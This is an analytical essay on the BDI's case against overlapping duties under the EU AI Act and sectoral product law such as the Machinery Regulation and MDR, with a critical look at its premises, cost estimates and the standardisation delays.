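# The BDI's argument against double regulation of AI in products under the EU AI Act

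## How EU law regulates a product that contains AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, as well as AI inside physical products such as machines, lifts and medical devices. EU safety laws applied to those products long before 2024, so a manufacturer who builds AI into one of them can have duties under two laws for the same software.

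The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) calls this double regulation and wants it to end. Its members are 38 trade associations, according to its *Members* page; companies cannot join directly. Through those associations, the BDI claims to speak for more than 100,000 companies with around eight million employees in Germany (*Our mission Statement*, 2023).

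### The New Legislative Framework

Most EU law on industrial products follows a common template, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). It grew out of the "New Approach" of 1985 and took its present form in 2008, in Decision 768/2008/EC. According to the BDI's position paper *Revision des New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (2026), about 30 laws are based on the NLF. Each is a sectoral law, meaning a law for one class of products. Each law states what a product must achieve, and technical standards describe how to achieve it.

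Machinery is one example. The Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

A machine builder starts from the essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. One is that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. To find out which requirements apply, the builder carries out a risk assessment, which involves setting the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, identifying the hazards, and estimating how likely and how severe an injury would be. The builder must then reduce the risks in this order: design out hazards where possible, add protective measures for those that remain, and warn the user about any risks still left.

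None of this tells an engineer how quickly a robot arm has to stop. For that there are harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but there is a strong reason to do so. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity: authorities treat it as meeting the requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A manufacturer who goes another way has to make the whole case from scratch. (The system therefore depends on standards arriving on time, and those for the AI Act have not.)

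Next comes conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the product meets the requirements. The NLF offers a set of procedures labelled A to H. Under Module A the manufacturer does everything alone. The other routes bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the job. Which routes are open depends on the sectoral law, and the Machinery Regulation has three regimes:

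- For machinery that does not appear in its Annex I, the manufacturer uses Module A.
- For machinery in Annex I, Part B, such as circular saws and many metal presses, the manufacturer may use Module A only after following harmonised standards (or substitute specifications from the Commission) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body has to take part.
- For the six categories in Annex I, Part A, a notified body always takes part. It can examine a sample of the type, verify a single unit, or approve the manufacturer's whole quality system.

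The BDI's paper points out that manufacturers can use Module A for most products across the NLF.

The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product. If several EU laws apply, one declaration covers them all. The manufacturer puts the CE marking on the machine, followed by the notified body's number if one was involved. After that, no member state may block the sale on grounds that the Regulation covers.

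Public authorities mostly get involved after this point. The BDI describes market surveillance as national authorities checking products at random or according to risk. They can order a recall. The machine builder must keep the technical documentation available to them for ten years, including source code where they need it to check compliance. So for most machines, nobody outside the company examines the design before sale, and a rule that requires a notified body significantly changes cost and timing.

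### How the AI Act connects to product law

The AI Act uses the same system of requirements, standards, conformity assessment and CE marking, and it provides for overlap with other product laws. Recital 46 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024) restates the general rule that several EU product laws may apply to one product, which can go on sale only when it complies with all of them. Under the same recital, manufacturers should have flexibility in how they organise that compliance.

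The Act's heaviest duties, short of an outright ban, fall on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, and Annex III of the Act lists such uses, recruitment and credit scoring among them. The route that matters for the BDI's argument is the product route in Article 6(1), which has two conditions. Both must hold:

1. The AI system is intended as a safety component of a product under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
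2. That product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment under the sectoral law.

In the 2024 text a safety component was a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Either was enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the failure test with a household gas appliance. AI that optimises combustion has an energy-saving purpose, not a safety purpose. But if its malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire, it is a safety component all the same. AI that merely learns when the household likes its heating on is not, because an error means a cold evening or a higher bill. (The Machinery Regulation defines the same term more narrowly, and the BDI objects to the mismatch between the two laws.)

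The third-party condition makes the AI Act depend on decisions that legislators made for other reasons in sectoral law. The clearest case is medical devices, where the law requires a notified body to assess medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones. AI in a device that medical law ranks as medium-risk can therefore be high-risk under the AI Act, as Recital 51 acknowledges.

For a system that meets both conditions, the duties stand in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 of the Act as first published, which the AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) page reproduces. In plain words, the provider has to:

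- run a risk management process over the system's whole life (Article 9);
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and check it for bias (Article 10);
- write technical documentation before sale and keep it current (Article 11);
- build in automatic logging of events (Article 12);
- give the businesses that use the system instructions good enough to interpret its output (Article 13);
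- design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it (Article 14);
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- maintain a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting (Article 17).

Machinery law already includes several of these requirements, such as risk assessment and technical documentation, but its counterpart to the data requirements is much less obvious.

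The manufacturer of such a product follows the sectoral procedure, a single assessment that also covers the AI requirements, so the Act does not require a second certificate. The Act also lets companies add the AI-specific risk and quality work to systems they already run. The European Commission concludes from this that companies can avoid duplicating any work, but the BDI disagrees.

### Section A and Section B of Annex I

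All of this applies only to part of Annex I, which has two sections that the AI Act treats quite differently. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* page gives the full list with later changes marked. In 2024 the list looked like this.

| | Product laws in 2024 | How the high-risk requirements reach the product |
|---|---|---|
| **Section A** | Machinery; toys; recreational craft; lifts; equipment for explosive atmospheres; radio equipment; pressure equipment; cableways; personal protective equipment; gas appliances; medical devices; in vitro diagnostic devices | Directly, side by side with the sectoral law |
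| **Section B** | Civil aviation security; two- and three-wheel vehicles; farm and forestry vehicles; marine equipment; railways; approval of motor vehicles; general safety of motor vehicles; civil aviation, as far as drones are concerned | Only through later rules under the sectoral law |

The twelve laws in Section A follow the NLF. The eight in Section B mostly belong to older systems, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle or aircraft before anyone may sell it. Little of the AI Act applied to Section B products beyond the classification rule and a group of amending articles. Those articles changed the vehicle, rail, marine and aviation laws so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Recital 49 adds that this should not interfere with each sector's existing authorities and procedures.

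A carmaker with a high-risk AI system had no direct duties under Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. AI requirements would apply to it only through vehicle approval law, in a form the Commission decided. A maker of factory robots, by contrast, had to comply with the Act itself. The BDI's central demand amounts to treating more products the way the Act treated cars, and an amendment in July 2026 did this for machinery by moving it from Section A to Section B.

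The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) sets out, was originally to apply in general from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. The bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, while the product route in Article 6(1) was to apply last, from 2 August 2027. Machine builders therefore faced a new Machinery Regulation in January 2027 and the AI Act's high-risk duties just over six months later. The requirements for products under Section B had no comparable deadline, because they depended on rules that the Commission had yet to write.

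### A factory robot under the 2024 text

A robot arm in a factory cell is one example of a product that can contain AI. A camera monitors the cell, and a machine-learning model stops the arm when a person comes near.

The vision system is clearly a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The Commission's draft guidelines use a nearly identical system as their example for machinery.

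Industrial robots as such appear in neither part of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, so an ordinary robot goes through Module A, which does not involve a notified body. Part A of the annex lists six categories that a notified body must assess, and two of them concern safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers such a safety component when a supplier sells it separately. The other covers a machine with such a system built in, and the notified body then assesses only that system. If the vision system fits this description, it meets both conditions of Article 6(1) of the AI Act. It is then high-risk, and the Act's full list of duties applies on top of the Machinery Regulation.

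The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the phrase covers only systems that keep learning after sale, or also models that learned during training and then stayed fixed. The narrower reading would exclude most deployed systems, which are fixed after training.

If a fixed model falls outside Part A, a vision system sold as a separate product would still fall under Part B's entry for "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". The manufacturer can then use Module A, which requires no third-party assessment, if it has followed the right harmonised standards. The European Commission considers the AI high-risk even when this option is available, because the law puts this category of product under stricter scrutiny and a manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot alter the classification. It relies on a recital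 in the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, where legislators adopted the same view for toys.

That is decent support, but it comes from a different law, and the wording of Article 6(1) ("required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment") fits the opposite reading better. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) do not settle the question either, because they are a draft and state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

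Annex I also seems to have a gap, because Part A has a separate entry for built-in learning systems but Part B has none for built-in person detectors. If a robot maker develops a fixed model in-house, for its own robots only, those robots may fall outside Annex I. They would then go through Module A and the AI would not be high-risk, even though it does the same job of protecting people in the robot cell.

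Suppose the same arm has no camera, and its AI reads vibration and motor current to predict when the gearbox will need servicing. If the prediction is wrong, the production line stops unexpectedly or someone replaces a good part too early. The AI is not a safety component, because its purpose is to avoid downtime and its errors cost money without endangering anyone. Article 6(1) therefore does not apply, and the manufacturer has none of the duties in Articles 9 to 15. The robot goes through Module A as before.

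But predictive maintenance software can be a safety component. If the model monitors the brakes that hold the arm up, it would be one, because a missed warning could drop the arm on a worker. The draft guidelines count detecting maintenance needs as a safety function where neglecting them may lead to physical harm. A manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by describing the software as a cost-saving tool in the manual, because the failure test depends on what happens when the system goes wrong. The software's classification would then depend, like that of the camera system, on whether the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess it.

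## The argument that the same product is regulated twice

### How the BDI's demand changed

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the BDI liked the idea of sorting AI by risk. Its first complaint, which had little to do with double regulation, was that too much would count as high-risk. In *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, the BDI argued that the definition of high-risk would catch less risky industrial applications and deter small companies from developing them.

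By September 2023 the BDI was treating the overlap with product law as a separate complaint. Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text, and Polina Khubbeeva went through it article by article in a BDI position paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023). The BDI wanted tightly regulated industries, such as medical devices and aviation, to have "sectorial treatment" under their own laws. It also objected to Parliament's amendment to Article 8, which covers compliance with the high-risk requirements, because it feared the amendment would interfere with existing product law and widen the overlap.

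In its position paper *Digital Omnibus on AI* of 23 February 2026, the BDI called for merging Sections A and B of Annex I and applying the Section B approach to every product law on the list. AI requirements would then enter each sectoral law step by step. On 12 March it signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), in which 48 associations, by DIGITALEUROPE's count, made much the same demand. (DIGITALEUROPE is a Brussels trade association for digital industry.)

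The BDI went further in a press statement during the final negotiations, which ended in a deal on the night of 6 May 2026. Holger Lösch, its deputy director general, wanted applications already covered by machinery law "excluded from the scope of the AI Act".

Integration and exclusion are different demands. If the AI Act requires a robot maker to check the training data of its vision system, integration would keep that duty by moving it into the Machinery Regulation. Under exclusion, the maker would have to check the data only if machinery law required it, which so far it does not. Lösch may have meant that the AI Act should stop applying directly and that machinery law should take over its requirements, since he also asks in the statement for AI to be "clearly anchored" in product law. But he does not ask for any new AI requirements there.

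### Three meanings of double regulation

The phrase can also refer to three problems, which need different solutions. The first is having the same duty under two laws. For example, both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act require a robot builder to assess the risks of a safety system. The second is having to prove the same thing twice. A single risk analysis would satisfy both laws, but the builder has to write it up in two files or pay for two assessments. Merging the procedures would solve this even if both duties stayed in force. The third is that the two laws may define the same term differently. Solving that requires changing the wording, because a shared file would not help.

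The BDI gave an example of conflicting definitions in January 2026, in its paper on the NLF. Article 3(14) of the AI Act, in the 2024 text, counted any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property as a safety component. Article 3(3) of the Machinery Regulation covers only components that protect persons, that a manufacturer sells separately, and that the machine does not need for its basic function. A camera system that a robot maker builds only into its own robots was therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. So was an AI controller whose failure could wreck a machine without hurting anyone. The BDI argued that this leaves manufacturers and assessment bodies unsure how to classify AI in machines, and proposed that EU legislators justify every departure from the NLF's standard definitions in a recital. (The 2026 amendment has since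 changed the AI Act's definition.)

Manufacturers can still comply with both laws despite this mismatch, though a small firm may need a lawyer to sort it out. DIGITALEUROPE sees a worse conflict in medical devices. In its *Q&A* (2026) on the merger, it argues that manufacturers cannot both reduce risk as far as technically feasible, as the AI Act requires, and follow the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which accepts risks that the clinical benefit justifies. This seems overstated, because Article 9 of the AI Act also permits acceptable residual risks, and the MDR also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

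DIGITALEUROPE makes a stronger argument about software updates. The AI Act has rules for a "substantial modification", a change not foreseen in the original conformity assessment, while the MDR has rules for a "significant change". The same update could require regulatory action under one law and not under the other.

### The argument in steps

The BDI does not set out its argument formally, but it can be reconstructed like this:

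1. Product law already controls the risks of AI in products.
2. What the AI Act adds is more procedure than safety.
3. The overlap costs companies money and discourages investment.
4. Therefore AI duties belong in sectoral law, which must not go beyond the AI Act.

### What product law already covers

To check the first premise, TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies, searched the twelve laws in Section A for rules on AI, self-evolving systems or autonomous systems. Its *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) found none in eleven of them, including the MDR. The 2025 Toy Safety Regulation mentions AI only in its recitals, which refer toy makers to the AI Act.

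The Machinery Regulation is the exception. The table compares the main duties under the Machinery Regulation and the MDR with those under the AI Act, largely following TÜV AI.Lab's interpretation.

| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk management** | Covers health, safety and fundamental rights | Covers safety, including risks from self-evolving behaviour | Extensive, and weighs benefit against risk |
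| **Data quality** | Representative data, with checks for bias | No rule on training data | No rule on training data, but clinical evidence of performance |
| **Logging** | Automatic logging of events | Records of safety-relevant decisions in self-evolving systems | No AI-specific rule |
| **Human oversight** | People can oversee, override and stop the system | People can correct self-evolving systems; ergonomic rules for operators | No AI-specific rule |
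| **Fundamental rights** | Part of risk management | No product requirement | No product requirement |

Several of the machinery rules apply only to "self-evolving" systems, a disputed term. TÜV AI.Lab interprets it narrowly, so in its view these rules do not cover models that stay fixed after training.

The companies behind TÜV AI.Lab sell assessments, so they have an interest in keeping the AI Act's requirements. But anyone can check the finding against the legal texts, and DIGITALEUROPE does not dispute it. It replies that the finding describes the law as it stands, and that the merger would add AI requirements to each sectoral law. This works as a defence of integration, but it abandons the first premise, since nobody would need to add requirements that product law already contained.

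The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board have jointly adopted guidance for medical devices. According to NSF's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on interplay between MDR, IVDR and AI Act* (2025), it lists data governance, transparency, human oversight and post-market monitoring as areas where the AI Act introduces new requirements.

A product law can cover AI risks without mentioning AI, because product law mostly deals with hazards, whatever causes them. If a robot arm hits someone because its vision model failed, the machine is unsafe in the same way as one with a broken relay. On this view, the law should require that the camera system works and leave the method to the manufacturer.

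It is harder to show that a vision model works than to show that an ordinary light barrier does. An engineer can test a light barrier by putting a rod in the beam, and it will respond to an arm in the same way. A vision model may recognise people in ten thousand test images and then miss a worker who is crouching or wearing an unusual jacket. TÜV AI.Lab lists large errors after seemingly small changes in the input among the risks specific to AI. Whether a model has this weakness depends partly on the people and poses in its training data. Product law covers the injury, but neither the Machinery Regulation nor the MDR has a rule about which people and poses that data must include.

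Fundamental rights matter less in a robot cell than in recruitment, though a person detector that works worse for some groups of workers is both a safety and a discrimination problem. The BDI has resisted the Act's fundamental rights requirements from early on. In 2023 it objected to including fundamental rights in risk management because it was unclear how anyone would evaluate or reduce such a broad risk. In the same paper it rejected a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, arguing that risk management would already cover the subject, which is inconsistent with its first objection.

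In February 2026 the BDI again asked for the deletion of the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, arguing this time that assessments under EU data protection law cover practically the same concerns. It described the assessment as a duty for providers. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) points out that the duty falls on certain deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deleting it would therefore not relieve a robot maker of any obligation.

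KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, represents employers, workers, government and the statutory accident insurers. It agrees with the BDI about procedures but not about requirements. In its response to the AI Omnibus, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung im Hinblick auf die Vereinfachung der Umsetzung* (2026), KAN calls the sectoral assessment procedures long established and reliable. It particularly wants them for AI products derived from older products without AI, whose ordinary hazards still need a thorough assessment. But it wants the AI Act to keep strict requirements for protecting workers. It welcomed a proposal to include the provider's quality management system in the sectoral assessment, and opposed a long delay for products. It took no position on the merger.

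### How much of the work companies can merge

Lösch demanded "no parallel documentation or conformity obligations". The 2024 AI Act already partly met this demand. Article 8(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, allows providers to integrate the necessary testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that product law requires. One stated purpose is to avoid duplication. Article 43(3) provides for a single assessment under the sectoral procedure.

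The robot's manufacturer could keep one technical file and add the evidence on the vision model to it. A notified body with the right designation could examine everything together. Medical device makers have the same option, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), as long as they still fully meet both sets of requirements.

DIGITALEUROPE is inconsistent on this point. In one answer in its Q&A, it claims that manufacturers must run two "legally distinct" conformity assessments that they cannot merge. A few pages later, it correctly explains that under Article 43(3) the sectoral assessment includes the AI requirements. At least as the law is written, the claim that manufacturers must prove the same thing twice is the weakest part of the complaint.

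Industry's better reply is that merging procedures does not remove overlapping duties. DIGITALEUROPE points out that Article 43(3) brings the AI Act's requirements into the sectoral assessment in full, even where sectoral law already has a similar duty. It adds that companies often cannot use the merged procedure because there are too few standards and notified bodies.

If two of the remaining overlapping duties are identical, one analysis can satisfy both, and Article 8(2) lets the company file it once. If they differ, the second adds a new requirement, so calling it duplication is misleading. The company still has to compare the two legal texts line by line to find out which duties are identical. That work does not improve safety, and it may be a considerable burden for a company without a legal department.

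This problem has a smaller remedy than moving whole sectors. Article 17(4) of the AI Act lets banks satisfy most of the Act's quality management duties by following the internal governance rules of financial law. Hacker and colleagues note that machinery has no comparable provision. A similar clause for machinery could list the AI Act duties that a machine builder meets by complying with the Machinery Regulation, and leave the rest in place.

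So the second premise is partly right. A second risk assessment would add little for a company that already does a good one. But rules on training data are harder to dismiss as mere procedure, because they concern a source of failure that a conventional product test can miss.

### What the overlap costs

The best-known figure comes from DIGITALEUROPE, which claimed in *AI omnibus* (2026), its press release on the May deal, that moving machinery out of Section A would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in "duplicative" costs in the first year. It cites *European AI Standards* (2025), for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI.

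The €600,000 is a sum of separate estimates. A footnote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, by DIGITALEUROPE's director general (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The certification estimate came from an interview with a medical technology company. The €300,000 is the top of a range from legal technology firms, whose software is not a product under Annex I. If the €300,000 already includes compliance staff, the sum counts their cost twice.

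The joint letter that the BDI signed breaks the same total down differently, into about €100,000 for staff, over €200,000 for certification, and 10 to 20 percent of management time. To reach that total, the management time would have to be worth up to €300,000, which implies a total management cost of roughly €1.5 million to €3 million a year. That is a lot for a firm with 50 employees, the size DIGITALEUROPE uses as its example.

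A bigger problem for the BDI's argument is that the interviewees were estimating what the AI Act would cost them, and duplication can account for only part of that cost. Kilian and Ebel also have interests in the matter. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Ebel works for CertifAI.

The letter also cites initial costs of €319,000 for a small firm, a figure from the Commission's impact assessment. The think tank CEPS, which carried out the study supporting that assessment with two partners, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that setting up a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, but that a company that already has one would not bear the full cost. The MDR requires medical device makers to have such a system.

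*Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, by the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for companies that can reuse what they have. ZVEI supports the merger and expects the actual costs to be higher, but even the upper figure is only about an eighth of €319,000. A small machine builder's costs may be somewhere in between, because the Machinery Regulation does not require every manufacturer to have a formal quality system.

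DIGITALEUROPE's Q&A also puts the burden of the "dual-track system" at €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published in 2021 by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, gave the same figure as the cost of the entire AI Act. CEPS objected at the time that the figure was grossly exaggerated. The Center had apparently applied an upper-end compliance cost of 17 percent to all AI investment, although CEPS expected only about a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk and companies already did part of the required work. Even an accurate estimate for the whole Act would not show how much its overlap with product law costs.

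The better evidence for the third premise is qualitative. In September and October 2025, Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Most interviewees viewed the AI Act broadly favourably. The researchers concluded that companies struggled most with overlap between EU laws, including between the AI Act and machinery and medical device law, and that the Act itself was not the main obstacle. Some companies said they limited or avoided high-risk AI because of the uncertainty. This supports the BDI's view that overlap deters companies, though 15 interviews cannot show how common that is, and Kilian co-authored this study too.

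However, an earlier study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel found that companies in regulated sectors such as healthcare seemed better placed to adapt to the AI Act than companies with no experience of product regulation. If so, the companies regulated twice are also the best prepared for the AI Act.

Bonefeld-Dahl gives an example of lost investment. Animals kept triggering a factory's safety light barriers at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people. It abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. She does not name the company. Some items on her list, such as penetration testing and evidence on bias, look more like additional work than repeated work. The example is also awkward for her side because the machine keeps running if the camera mistakes a person for an animal, so it seems reasonable to ask for evidence about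 how the model behaves with different people.

### Moving the duties into sectoral law

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would follow only if sectoral law also took over the AI duties reasonably soon. TÜV AI.Lab expects the necessary changes in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest and sees a gap of five to ten years before new rules apply. DIGITALEUROPE replies that this assumes a full legislative procedure for each law, whereas the Commission could act faster through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. DIGITALEUROPE calls any extra delay "negligible" but offers no timetable. It also argues that Section B already works for cars, but this is not much evidence because the 2024 Act set no deadline for the AI rules on cars.

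The BDI also demands "maximum harmonisation". In EU law the term usually means that member states may not add stricter national rules, but the BDI applies it to the EU's own sectoral measures. It wants none of these measures, including technical specifications, to go beyond the AI Act. It argues that companies would otherwise face inconsistent duties and different ideas of the state of the art in each sector. Parliament proposed a similar limit in March 2026.

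A limit of this kind would answer part of TÜV AI.Lab's objection that the merger would split AI regulation into twelve versions. But as the BDI words it, the limit would only stop sectors from requiring more than the AI Act, not from requiring less. This is hard to reconcile with the case for sectoral law, which is that specialists know the risks of their own products best. If specialists concluded that a surgical robot needed stricter rules than the AI Act provides, they could not adopt them.

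Hacker and colleagues, who also favour moving product laws from Section A to Section B, suggest a deadline as a safeguard. Legislators would have to update each sectoral law for AI by a fixed date, for example 2 August 2028, and any law not updated by then would return to Section A. Manufacturers would get the single set of rules that the BDI wants, but the AI Act's own duties would apply again if legislators failed to write those rules in time. In its February paper, the BDI calls for a "sequenced approach" to integration but proposes no such fallback.

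## Harmonised standards and conformity assessment in the BDI's case

Even if AI duties moved into sectoral law, manufacturers would still need technical standards to know how to test a vision model, and most of the standards for the AI Act do not exist yet. In its January 2026 paper on the NLF, the BDI argued that the whole system depends on having standards ready when a law takes effect.

### What a missing standard costs a manufacturer

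Without a cited standard, a manufacturer loses the presumption of conformity and, for some products, the right to use Module A.

Suppose a supplier sells the robot cell's vision system separately, with a fixed model, and the system falls under Part B of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation. Part B allows self-assessment under Module A only if the supplier applies harmonised standards or a substitute specification. If neither exists for such a model, the supplier must go to a notified body, however good its own tests are.

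The AI Act sets a similar condition for products covered by the laws in Section A of its Annex I. Some of these laws, such as those on toys and radio equipment, let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards skip third-party conformity assessment. For high-risk AI, Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this condition, which no longer affects machinery because machinery is now in Section B.

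For many other products, a standard does not affect who carries out the assessment. Medium-risk medical devices and machinery safety systems with self-evolving behaviour need a notified body with or without one. The BDI's point about losing Module A therefore does not apply to these products, though it is correct for some others.

### How long the standards take

The BDI's main figure is that a harmonised standard takes more than six years. *Revision der Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012 zur europäischen Normung* (2025), the BDI's response to a consultation on the EU's Standardisation Regulation, takes this figure from the regulation's official evaluation. Writing the standard takes a little over three years. Formal steps, such as preparing the Commission's request and citing the finished standard in the Official Journal, take a little under three. Citation alone takes about 11 months. These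 figures cover harmonised standards in general, not only those on AI.

In February 2026 the BDI said that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards for AI, and that a company typically needs at least 12 months to implement one. But companies can work on several standards at once, and can start from a published text before the Commission cites it. The BDI also does not list the 35 standards. The overview of AI standards work on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité includes technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, which a robot maker would not have to build into a product.

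CEN and CENELEC, the two European standardisation organisations writing the AI standards, have fallen behind schedule. They were due to release their draft standard on logging for comment in February 2025 but did so in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page. The cybersecurity draft reached the same stage more than eight months late, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page shows.

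In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of these measures, which assigns a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two organisations also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned this cut could undermine consensus. The BDI insists that faster work must not compromise quality or consensus.

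By early December 2026 only one of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had been both adopted and cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October. That is about three months, compared with the BDI's 11, though a single urgent standard is weak evidence about the rest. The draft on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). Standards on transparency, human oversight and the accuracy of computer vision were still in development when Luxembourg compiled its overview.

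EN 18286 also does not make Module A available, because it supports Article 17, while the condition in Article 43(3) concerns Articles 8 to 15. If the high-risk duties applied today, a toy maker that fully followed EN 18286, the only cited AI standard, would still need a notified body.

Those duties now apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028. The table shows how much time companies would have between citation and that date, based on the publication dates that iTeh Standards forecast in mid-2026.

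| Draft standard | Forecast publication | Time left if citation takes 3 months | Time left if citation takes 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | January 2027 | about 16 months | about 8 months |
| **Logging** | May 2027 | about 11 months | about 3 months |

If the Commission keeps up its recent pace, companies will have roughly the 12 months the BDI says they need. At its usual pace they will have less, and any further delay to the drafts would shorten that time. The BDI had asked for a postponement to August 2029, which would have left at least 15 months in every case in the table.

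### How the BDI would speed up standards

The BDI first proposes that work on standards begin before a new law passes. Once legislators have settled the law's essential requirements, the Commission would issue a provisional request so that the standardisation organisations could start. The Commission would later turn the provisional request into a regular one with only minor changes.

The Commission sent its request for AI standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and later amended it. The standards were late anyway. An early start probably helped, but it seems not to be enough when the subject is new and the law is still changing.

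The BDI also wants deadlines for the Commission, which sets them for the standardisation organisations but has none itself for preparing a request or assessing a finished standard. It particularly criticises the assessment, in which external consultants compare almost every harmonised standard with the request and the law, then check the whole document again after the committee has finished. If the result is negative, which the BDI says is common, the committee has to return to drafting. The BDI wants the consultants to raise objections while the committee is still writing.

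This seems to be its most promising proposal, because the formal steps take nearly half of the six years. By comparison, its plan to shorten three consultation and voting periods by four weeks each would save 12 weeks.

The BDI is much less keen on common specifications, technical rules the Commission adopts itself when there is no suitable standard. Like harmonised standards, they create a presumption of conformity. The BDI accepts them only as a temporary fallback when the standardisation organisations have refused a request, when a standard is seriously late and an extension is impossible, or when a standard does not properly cover the legal requirements. It argues that common specifications would tie up the same scarce experts. They also lack the formal link that European standards have to the international bodies ISO and IEC, so exporters could face one set of rules in Europe and another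 elsewhere.

That is a reasonable concern for an export industry, but it conflicts with the BDI's wish for more self-assessment. The Machinery Regulation and Article 43(3) accept common specifications in place of standards. A Commission specification for vision systems that detect people could let the supplier in the robot example use Module A while the committee is still debating the standard. The BDI would rather have CEN and CENELEC publish interim documents that give a temporary presumption of conformity. This could also work, but legislators would first have to change the Standardisation Regulation and the NLF.

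(The 2026 amendment also tells the Commission to request documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and sectoral law together. It must do so "without undue delay", but the standardisation organisations have no fixed date for delivering them.)

### Standards that decide questions of rights

A standard on bias may have to set an acceptable limit on how much worse a person detector can perform for one group of workers. Engineers cannot settle that limit by measurement, unlike the thickness of a test rod in a standard for a light barrier.

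Tretow (2026), in *Die Prüfungskompetenz der Europäischen Kommission bei der Veröffentlichung von harmonisierten Normen*, argues that private standards bodies become quasi-legislators when they weigh fundamental rights against economic freedoms, and that the Commission must therefore review the substance of a standard before citing it. A 2020 legal opinion for the German economics ministry concluded instead that the Commission should mostly check a standard for completeness and consistency with the request. Tretow replies that the Commission can rely on experts for technical detail but has to investigate when there are signs that a standard breaches EU law, especially where it involves value judgments. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to review the substance of the AI standards.

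The BDI replies that standards committees already follow democratically legitimate and transparent procedures. It accepts that the Commission must make sure standards meet the law, but wants clear limits on what the assessors may decide. In the same paper, however, it points out that industry provides most of the money, staff and expertise for the standards system. The BDI sees this as a reason to involve industry more closely in talks between the Commission and the standardisation organisations, while critics would see industry's large role as the problem.

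One of those critics, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the transparency and inclusiveness of the work on AI standards. After the Commission responded in February 2026, the Ombudsman acknowledged its efforts to make the process inclusive but told it that important issues remained. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, however, experts from the consumer body ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. Consumer groups can therefore take part, but they may not have as much influence as companies that can pay several engineers to attend committee meetings.

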